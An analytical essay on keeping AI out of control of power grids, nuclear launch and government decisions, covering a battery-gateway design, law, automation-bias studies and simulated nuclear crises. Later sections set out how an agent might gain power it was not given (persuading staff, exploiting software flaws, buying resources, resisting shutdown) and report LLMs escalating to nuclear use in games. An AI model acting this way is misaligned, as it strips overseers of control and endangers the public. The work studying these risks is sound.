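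All of this assumes that people can run the equipment without the AI. The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need in a failure, and recommend training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. They also advise companies to negotiate contracts that let them turn AI features off, and to ask suppliers whether their products can work without a constant internet connection. Regular drills without the AI show whether these measures work, but a drill held when electricity demand is low proves little about a heatwave. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace the workers who would step in.

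### A grid-balancing system under these limits

Supply and demand on a power grid must match at every moment, and batteries help by storing surplus electricity and releasing it when supply falls short. Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatts (MW) and has 200 batteries of 5 MW each, which can run at full power for two hours. Together they can supply 1,000 MW and hold 2,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). Ordinary software schedules them each day. The grid company wants an AI to improve that schedule every five minutes, using forecasts of sunshine, wind and demand.

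The largest power station in the region produces 400 MW. The company keeps 500 MW of fast reserve in case that station fails, which leaves 100 MW to spare.

The AI receives grid data over a one-way link. Its commands travel by a separate route to a gateway, a simple program that accepts only one number per battery. The AI can't open switches, change protection settings or alter the gateway. It still has a great deal of power over the grid, because it could switch every battery from full discharge to full charge, a swing of 2,000 MW, or four times the reserve.

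The company therefore has the gateway limit how far the AI can move the fleet from its schedule. The safe limit is 50 MW in either direction, half the spare reserve of 100 MW, because the AI could switch from one extreme to the other. With a limit of 100 MW, it could go from supplying 100 MW more than scheduled to 100 MW less, a swing of 200 MW. If the large power station failed at the same moment, the region would be short by 600 MW with only 500 MW of reserve.

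A limit on power doesn't limit total energy. An AI that wrongly discharged an extra 50 MW for a whole day would drain 1,200 MWh, more than half of what the batteries hold, leaving them low when people came home and turned on their ovens. So the gateway also needs to limit the total energy deviation from the schedule, say to 200 MWh.

| Limits on the AI | Largest swing | Most it could drain from full batteries in a day |
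|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MWh, within 2 hours |
| 100 MW either way | 200 MW | 2,000 MWh, within 20 hours |
| 50 MW either way | 100 MW | 1,200 MWh |
| 50 MW either way, 200 MWh in total | 100 MW | 200 MWh |

The gateway also has a cut-out that returns the batteries to the ordinary schedule if the grid becomes unstable, if the gateway's sensor readings differ from the AI's, or if the AI has been operating at a limit for half an hour. Because the AI is never more than 50 MW away from the schedule, disconnecting it causes only a small disturbance. The staff practice running the batteries without the AI one day each month. If the AI saves $20,000 a day, these drills cost $240,000 a year, or about 3% of the $7.3 million it would save without them.

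The main drawback is that the AI can use only a twentieth of the fleet's power. The company can loosen the limit by paying for more reserve. Each extra megawatt the AI is allowed to move in either direction requires two more megawatts of reserve, so letting it move 100 MW would take 600 MW of reserve, and letting it move 500 MW would take 1,400 MW. The company therefore pays in advance for the authority it gives the AI, instead of leaving its customers to bear the losses after a failure.

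Limiting the AI in each region still leaves a gap when regions share reserves, as connected regions often do because large power stations rarely fail at the same time. Suppose ten regions like this one share 1,000 MW of reserve, and each uses the same AI with the same 50 MW limit. If the ten copies make the same mistake together, they swing by 1,000 MW and use up the whole reserve before any power station has failed. No company would notice this by checking its own gateway, so the grid operator or a regulator has to add up the limits across all ten regions.

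### Law and guidance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, build in logging, meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, and design the systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The Act does not forbid AI from controlling infrastructure.

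It is unclear how much of that control the category covers. The Act defines safety components to include those whose failure would endanger people or property, which seems to cover the battery AI, at least without the gateway. But an explanatory passage at the start of the Act describes infrastructure safety components as ones that protect the system but are not necessary for it to function, such as a water pressure monitor. On that reading, an AI that only warns of danger could, oddly, face stricter rules than one that runs the grid.

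The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late.

The guidance from CISA and its partners goes further on the engineering but is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also tell operators to ask first whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. Log entries should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, which would help with the problem Wilden's expert described.

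Testing is harder. The agencies recommend trying an AI on test equipment before connecting it to live systems. But they acknowledge that existing international standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certification that infrastructure requires. Thapa and colleagues find a similar mismatch in research, where security researchers often assume they can test a system offline and see inside it, while operators have old equipment they can't stop and models they don't own.

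A company might follow voluntary guidance out of self-interest. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that firms and countries prepared for recurring AI accidents could overtake those that adopted AI first. It bases this on scenarios that assume different accident costs, so it shows only that resilience could be an advantage. In the battery example, a company that competes on price may still not buy extra reserve unless a regulator requires it.

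### Processes that need machine speed

Some processes move too fast for people to approve each step. If the 400 MW power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall from its normal 50 cycles a second (hertz). Suppose the spinning turbines in the region hold as much energy as they would produce in four seconds of full output, a typical amount for a grid with mostly large power stations. The frequency then falls at an initial rate of

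50 × 400 / (2 × 4 × 10,000) = 0.25 hertz per second

At that rate, the frequency would fall in four seconds to 49 hertz, the level at which European grids begin cutting off customers automatically. No engineer could read a request and approve it in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is to automate only the fast part, as with nuclear reactors. This works well here because each battery can measure the grid's frequency and follow a fixed rule that releases more power the further the frequency falls. The rule has one input, so engineers can test it over the entire range, which they can't do with a language model. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of control equipment, so a large model may be a poor choice for the fast part. The AI can still help with slower questions, such as which batteries to keep charged in reserve.

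The reply is less convincing for work that needs both speed and broad judgement. Defending a network is one example, since attackers can also use AI, and no fixed rule covers everything they might try. The program in CyberChain Reaction had this job. A company could let such an AI take only temporary measures, such as cutting off a suspicious computer for ten minutes unless an engineer extends it. This would limit the harm from a mistake, though even ten minutes could be too long for a control room to lose a computer.

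How often such cases arise depends on how infrastructure changes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI and deliberately don't look much beyond the world they describe. If more of the grid came to need decisions that require both speed and judgement, narrow automation would cover less of it.

### When AI prevents outages

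Limits on AI could also cause harm if AI prevents power outages. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how detailed weather forecasts let utilities trim branches near vulnerable lines and send out repair crews before a storm. American officials credit AI with finding weak points in the grid and modelling how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

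People can have nearly all of these benefits without giving AI control. A forecast is just as accurate if the AI can't operate a switch, and a crew has to cut the branches either way. Where quick switching shortens an outage, utilities already have ordinary automatic devices that isolate a damaged line and reconnect the rest. By withholding control, utilities lose whatever it would add beyond those devices and the AI's advice. That could be considerable after a large storm, when the best order for reconnecting thousands of customers is hard to work out, but an AI can plan the order and leave the switching to engineers.

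Efficiency is a harder case. CSIS notes that getting more capacity out of existing infrastructure is cheaper than building more, and AI is good at finding that capacity. In the example of the three lines, an AI might let the company carry 70 MW on each instead of 60, a sixth more power without new construction. This is safe only if something cuts demand quickly whenever a line fails. If the AI makes those cuts, the company can't turn it off without first finding another way to supply 10 MW, because the two lines that survive a failure can carry only 200 of the 210 MW its customers now use.

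## Human authority over nuclear, military and government decisions

Some critical processes are decisions, such as a president's order for a nuclear strike or a minister's cancellation of a pension. Other people carry out these decisions, so an AI system with the authority to make them wouldn't need its own access to a missile or a bank account.

### Who may order a nuclear launch

Governments agree more widely on withholding nuclear launch decisions from AI than on any other limit on AI control. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain say they have long kept people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) includes both statements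 and goes further than either.

In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress similarly declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for a positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration carries no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

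In its resolution of December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines explaining how they would keep that control. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 44 abstentions and 9 votes against, including those of the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. Fewer states opposed a broader resolution on AI in the military, which had passed in committee a month earlier by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

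The states that voted against the resolution say they follow its principle, but the resolution is broader than the American and Chinese affirmation, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could honour the affirmation while using AI to detect an attack, identify the attacker and draft the response, provided a person gave the order. The resolution covers all of those systems. This difference may explain some of the American opposition, but it explains less of the French and British opposition, because their own policy already extends to the actions that inform a decision.

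By late 2026, the principle of human control over nuclear weapons still had wide support but was not binding. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

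The wider setting is also poor, since New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House nevertheless considers AI one of the more promising subjects for nuclear cooperation. It argues that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that this matters more than the fast pace of AI development, which is often raised as an objection to any agreement.

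Countries agree less about other weapons. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition had weakened that commitment, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the United States also resisted, and that the talks did not settle whether any future rules would be legally binding.

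### The warning that comes before the decision

A leader who keeps sole authority over a launch still depends on what others report. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present the information.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed how much depends on this stage. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he decided what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

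Scepticism like his is sensible even when the warning system is very good, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. An officer who believed every alarm because the system is right on 99.99% of days would be wrong about 99% of the time.

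| What reports the attack | Days on which it is falsely reported | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| One system with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two systems that fail independently | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Two systems that make the same errors | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Better AI could help a good deal by reducing false alarms, but a second, independent source of warning data helps much more. AI could also remove that independence without anyone noticing. If a military runs both its satellite and its radar data through the same model, the two sources can agree because the model has misread both. Requiring a person to give the launch order does not prevent this error.

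Daryl Kimball makes a similar criticism in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. He proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This shift would probably do more for human authority than any rule about AI, because leaders would have more time to check the evidence before deciding.

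### When a human decision is real

An officer can keep the formal authority to decide after losing the effective authority to refuse bad advice. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, describes how formal and effective authority separate in military systems that spread an action across models, operators, companies and public authorities. People may remain formally responsible while the practical ability to understand and intervene becomes fragmented. They can't use their authority over something they see but don't understand. In Csernatoni's civilian example, unauthorised messages between AI agents were visible inside OpenAI from May 2026, but nobody understood what they meant until a security alert in July.

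An AI that only advises can gain power by being fast. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and reaching the leader take up much of that time. If the leader has six minutes left and a second analysis takes an hour, the AI's analysis largely determines the decision.

Having to review many decisions quickly can also weaken human control. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the account is accurate, the officers had formal authority over every strike but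 could have caught only the most obvious mistakes at that speed.

The adviser may also control what the decision-maker sees, which could let it largely determine the outcome even when a human makes every decision. Suppose a commander has ten possible responses to an attack, and her AI adviser shows her three, from which she always picks her favorite. An adviser that knew her preferences could get any of her top eight responses chosen by showing it with two that she likes less.

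An AI adviser that unintentionally leaves out options limits a commander's choice as much as one that does so deliberately. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure lists of options that lack creative solutions. A commander can guard against this by having a separate team list its options before anyone looks at the AI's, but only if there is time.

### How readily people defer

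Experiments suggest that people often follow automated advice when it is wrong, even in their own field. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

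*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a decision closer to a military one. Across two experiments, 558 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a second opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers, and they had little more than a brief memory of the image to weigh against the robot's opinion, though a commander looking at an unclear drone image may not have much more to go on.

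People don't always defer to AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training could help, but that a short course might be worse than no training.

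Following a machine's recommendations is sometimes the right policy. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in chess a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. Effective human authority depends on how people respond to the machine's errors. If testers planted wrong recommendations in a military exercise and officers followed four in five, requiring the officers' approval would protect against only a fifth of such errors.

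### What models did in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders may defer to AI advice, the content of that advice matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

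On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one and told only that side that the change was an accident.

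| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached full nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a slightly less extreme choice. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of them. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing.

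GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it. When a scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game. Tests limited to open-ended crises would have made it look like the safest of the three models. This illustrates the problem with letting AI earn trust through small tasks, because the model behaved very differently once the situation changed, even though it had no hidden aim.

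The evidence for that change is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If deadlines made no difference, there would still be about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins fell in the eight deadline games. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The study has bigger limits. The states were fictional, the game had winners, and some leaders were told in their prompts that the opportunity might not come again. Models that play a ruthless leader under these conditions may be good at following a script. Payne did not have people play the same game, so the study can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The models were also well behind the best available by the end of the year.

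Earlier work points the same way, though. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found escalatory tendencies in several language models in simpler conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with people, and found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but militaries are already exploring their use as advisers. The concessions that the models left unused matter most in that role. If an adviser listed only the actions these models were willing to take, a president might never see the option of backing down. A model asked to list every option might well include concessions, and researchers should test that separately, with and without a deadline.

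### Ministers, managers and legal persons

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet as a minister responsible for public procurement. He presented it as a way to end corruption in government contracts. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant that helped citizens obtain documents. The president's decree gave Rama responsibility for creating and running a virtual minister, but it did not make the software a minister in its own right.

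Formal authority therefore stayed with a person. Whether Diella had power depended on less visible arrangements, such as who set the criteria for comparing bids, whether officials could overturn a ranking, and whether a losing company could get an explanation. An AI with no title could have more power over contracts if officials always signed whatever it ranked first. The title could also hide the people behind the system, letting whoever writes the criteria present a political choice as the machine's.

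Companies face the same question with less publicity. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, asks when in a process a person needs to be involved, rather than just notified. She runs a company that sells AI-based software for investor relations, but the distinction is a good one. For example, a manager who learns of a dismissal after the system has sent the letter has only been notified. Bolling cites a Deloitte report in which almost three quarters of companies planned to use AI agents within two years, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

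Companies and governments may also gain less than they expect from handing judgement to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be, and that people are already near that limit. If so, a government loses little by leaving foreign policy decisions to people. If they are wrong, refusing AI control will become a greater disadvantage with each generation of models.

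Legal personhood would give AI a more general kind of power. It lets an entity own property, make contracts and go to court, and companies already have it. An AI with legal personhood could rent computers, hire staff and pay lawyers, and courts would enforce its agreements. Least privilege would then be very hard to apply, because money can buy almost any affordance. The AI's power could also grow without anyone granting it more. An AI that started with $1 million and grew it by 20% a year would have about $38 million after 20 years.

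Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that letting AIs own property and trade would make people safer. They argue that an AI with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them has a reason to attack people before they shut it down, and that property and trade would give it something to lose from conflict. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue against legal personhood for AI in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), because people could use artificial legal persons to escape responsibility and the law would have no good way to hold those artificial persons to account.

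The safety argument for AI personhood depends on the AI having goals of its own, being strong enough to threaten people, and still being weak enough to need trade. Giving personhood to a weaker system would add to its power without removing any danger, while a much stronger system might no longer have reason to keep its bargains. In 2024, Utah barred its government from recognising AI as a legal person. But the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may allow something close to legal personhood anyway, through a company whose operating agreement commits it to do whatever a program decides.

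### Rubber stamps and reserved decisions

Requiring a person to approve everything an AI does would be a poor response to these risks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it one of two extremes, the other being to rely on alignment and leave safety to the AI while it runs. They expect constant approval to turn into rubber-stamping because it removes most of the benefit of automation, and they stress that constant approval is only one form of human oversight.

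They prefer methods in between, such as auditing and monitoring. Auditing means checking a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, while monitoring means watching it in operation and stepping in when it behaves unexpectedly. They also mention AI systems that learn to pass uncertain or risky decisions to a person, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones.

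Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Officials who carefully recheck 50 random claims a day have a 64% chance of finding at least one error on the first day, and a 99% chance within five days. This takes a twentieth of the work of rechecking every claim. But the officials still miss about 19 of the 20 errors each day, which is tolerable only if claimants can appeal and get their money back.

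Auditing a sample of decisions works when there are many similar ones and each mistake is small and reversible. Decisions to use nuclear weapons or start a war meet none of these conditions, so the case for requiring a human decision is strongest there. Because such decisions are rare and may never arise, automating them would save almost no labour, which greatly weakens the usual objection to human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of constant approval doesn't conflict with this, because they exclude military AI from their analysis.

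It would also make sense to let only people decide whether to give an AI more authority. If an AI can expand its own permissions, or approve another copy's request for more, it could give itself or that copy control over any other decision reserved for people.

Formally reserving a decision for humans isn't enough. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also argues this and calls for operational safeguards. Because these decisions are rare, leaders get no practice making them. They would need exercises in which the AI is sometimes wrong, evidence that doesn't pass through the same model, and enough time to use both.

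The main argument against requiring human control is deterrence. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want retaliation to happen without them. But an automatic response to a false alarm would start the war it was supposed to deter, and nobody in Petrov's position could stop it. A country with missile submarines that can survive a first strike gives up little by waiting for a person to decide. It will be harder to persuade a country whose weapons might not survive the first half hour, because it could lose the ability to retaliate while waiting.

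## Whether a capable system can gain power it was not given

An electricity company can keep an AI behind a gateway, and a government can reserve launch decisions for people. Both measures assume that the AI stays within the limits people set. The main objection to withholding control is that a capable enough system would get past them. If capability eventually yields power by itself, refusing access protects people only from weaker systems. Premise 3 of the argument, that a system's access depends mainly on what people grant it, would then be false for the most capable systems, where relying on it would do the most damage.

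### Four routes to power

Suppose the company refuses to let an agent operate the grid's switches. The agent could persuade an engineer to operate them, or exploit a flaw in the software that keeps it out. It could earn money and pay for computers, services or people's work. It could also do its permitted job so well that the company keeps widening its access.

The last route requires no wrongdoing by the agent. It leads to granted power, though perhaps more than anyone would have agreed to at the start, and how far it goes depends on whether people keep refusing. The other three lead to acquired power, and each depends on something outside the agent. Persuasion requires someone with authority who will listen, exploiting a software flaw requires access to the software, and earning money requires an account and a customer.

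### Why most goals favour gaining power

The usual explanation for why a system would try to gain power is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. More computing power would help an agent calculate digits of pi or sell shoes, and it can do neither once someone switches it off. It may therefore resist shutdown or gather resources even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have replied that this worry comes from imagining machines as people.

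Turner and colleagues, who measure power by how well an agent can achieve a range of goals, showed that the argument doesn't depend on human-like drives. They proved this by counting goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is one end state, or carry on and later choose among eight others. It cares only about the long run, so it chooses the end state that scores highest under its goal. For each goal under which shutdown scores highest, we can construct eight that favour carrying on by swapping shutdown's score with that of each other end state in turn. Ignoring ties, goals that favour carrying on therefore outnumber goals that favour shutdown by eight to one.

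The theorems extend this to much more complicated environments. If one side's options include a copy of all the other side's options, then for any set of scores, at least as many rearrangements of those scores favour the larger side as favour the smaller. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure, because shutdown leads to a single state that the agent cannot leave. But the result depends on the agent looking ahead. An agent that cares only about its next step, and whose possible rewards all follow the same distribution, is equally likely to prefer either side.

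The theorems also assume a finite number of states and an agent that always takes the best action for its goal, which no real system does. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of perfect behaviour. It extends the result to many kinds of decision-makers that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any whose decisions depend only on the expected value of outcomes.

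The biggest gap in the argument is that counting goals doesn't predict which goal a system will have. Developers train a model towards particular behaviour, which can include shutting down on request, rather than drawing a goal at random from every possible rearrangement. The eight-to-one ratio is a good reason to expect trouble from a carelessly chosen goal, but it is weak evidence about a carefully chosen one.

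Gaining power also has to be worth the risk. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that an AI would rationally attempt a takeover only if it thought the attempt had a realistic chance of success. The same holds for smaller attempts. Suppose an agent scores 0.6 by doing its task with the access it has, 0.9 if it obtains wider access, and 0 if people catch it and shut it down. Trying to obtain wider access raises its expected score only if the chance of success is above two thirds.

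Withholding access lowers that chance. If it fell from 80% to 40%, the same agent with the same goal would do better to stick to its task. So withholding control can reduce both a system's ability to gain power and its reason to try. But a more capable successor could bring the chance back up to 80%, and an agent that misjudges its odds might still seek power even when the chance is low.

### Defending against a stronger opponent

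AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case as long as AI stays fairly weak. Its reply to their essay calls control an important part of a safety plan and grants that auditing and monitoring might work indefinitely on systems of modest ability. In the group's own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But the group expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and doubts that ordinary precautions would hold after that.

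To explain why, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password will probably keep out everyone else, but nothing can be done against Mossad. The reply argues that ordinary computer security relies on three assumptions: that defenders know for certain who some of their friends and enemies are, that no attacker will spend a state's resources on them in particular, and that attackers can't escape or transform the legal order. A hostile superintelligence would violate all three. Intelligence agencies can't rely on these assumptions either, so they work hard to make sure their own staff are loyal, which is their equivalent of alignment.

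The comparison with Mossad is a better argument for alignment than against withholding control. Intelligence agencies check their officers' loyalty, but they also limit which secrets each officer can see because the checks sometimes fail. Mossad is dangerous largely because a government gives it money, staff and legal protection. The comparison would apply to an AI only once it had obtained similar support, and whether it could is the point in dispute.

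AI Futures Project also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for talking about power instead of intelligence. It cites a satirical 2017 paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to prove that no machine can be larger than a person. People may disagree about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. AI Futures Project argues that a large enough gap in intelligence would similarly make the fine distinctions irrelevant. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence is too vague to discuss. It does less to show that intelligence brings power, because power also depends on circumstances, just as a jumbo jet needs fuel and a runway to fly.

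Aguirre's *Control Inversion* makes the strongest version of the objection. It defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that people could not have this degree of control over a superintelligence. On this view, control is adversarial, so people would be competing against a faster, more strategic and more capable system, and they would lose no matter what constraints it started with.

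The doubtful part of the claim is "whatever constraints". In most contests, a large enough handicap can make up for a difference in ability, as when a strong chess player starts without a queen against a beginner. Nobody knows how large a handicap would be enough against a superintelligence, or whether people could keep it in place, since the AI might obtain what they had withheld from it.

### Authority, trust and many copies

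Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives a reason to think a capable system would find it hard to gain power it was not given. If power comes mainly from authority and trust, a system can't obtain it just by reasoning well. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

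That example concerns groups. Patel, following the economist Garett Jones, argues that intelligence is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to how well a country does, because clever societies cooperate and save more. He therefore expects AI-run firms to outcompete others in the ordinary way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay replied that AI would already be a group, because thousands of nearly identical copies of one model could pursue the same goals, and people might be unable to stop them or even notice. Human groups have to combine the talents of a physicist, a politician and a manager, who may want different things, while one model could in principle have all three.

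The reply is strong because it uses Patel's own point about groups. But it depends on the copies sharing goals and cooperating well, which their common origin doesn't guarantee. It also doesn't address trust. A thousand copies that nobody trusts would have no more authority than one, and would still need to persuade, pay, or bypass people.

### How well AI forecasts

Forecasting matters here because a system that could predict events better than anyone else could plan around people's defences and make money in markets. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will clearly beat trained people at it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information from the available data, so huge amounts of computation don't give a machine the decisive advantage they do in chess. Better data can raise the limit on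 accuracy, and human teams can use better AI too.

AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have placed it at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later found "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, and then learned how to combine their forecasts.

AI has quickly caught up with human superforecasters. ForecastBench measures accuracy with Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and projected a tie in November 2026. The tie seems to have come early. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*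 reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in disputing this, but its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, although teams do better. Some systems may also be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices the testers showed it.

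The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by pitting a team of professionals against a team of bots each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
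| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 about 94% of the time. Professionals still took the top four individual places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Some sceptics have changed their minds, including de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. He had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

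This half of the prediction still holds, but only just. In about a year, the bots went from clearly losing to tying. A continued tie would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that skilled people are already near the limit, while a lead for the bots over the next few seasons would refute it. Using more bots did not improve the forecasts, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

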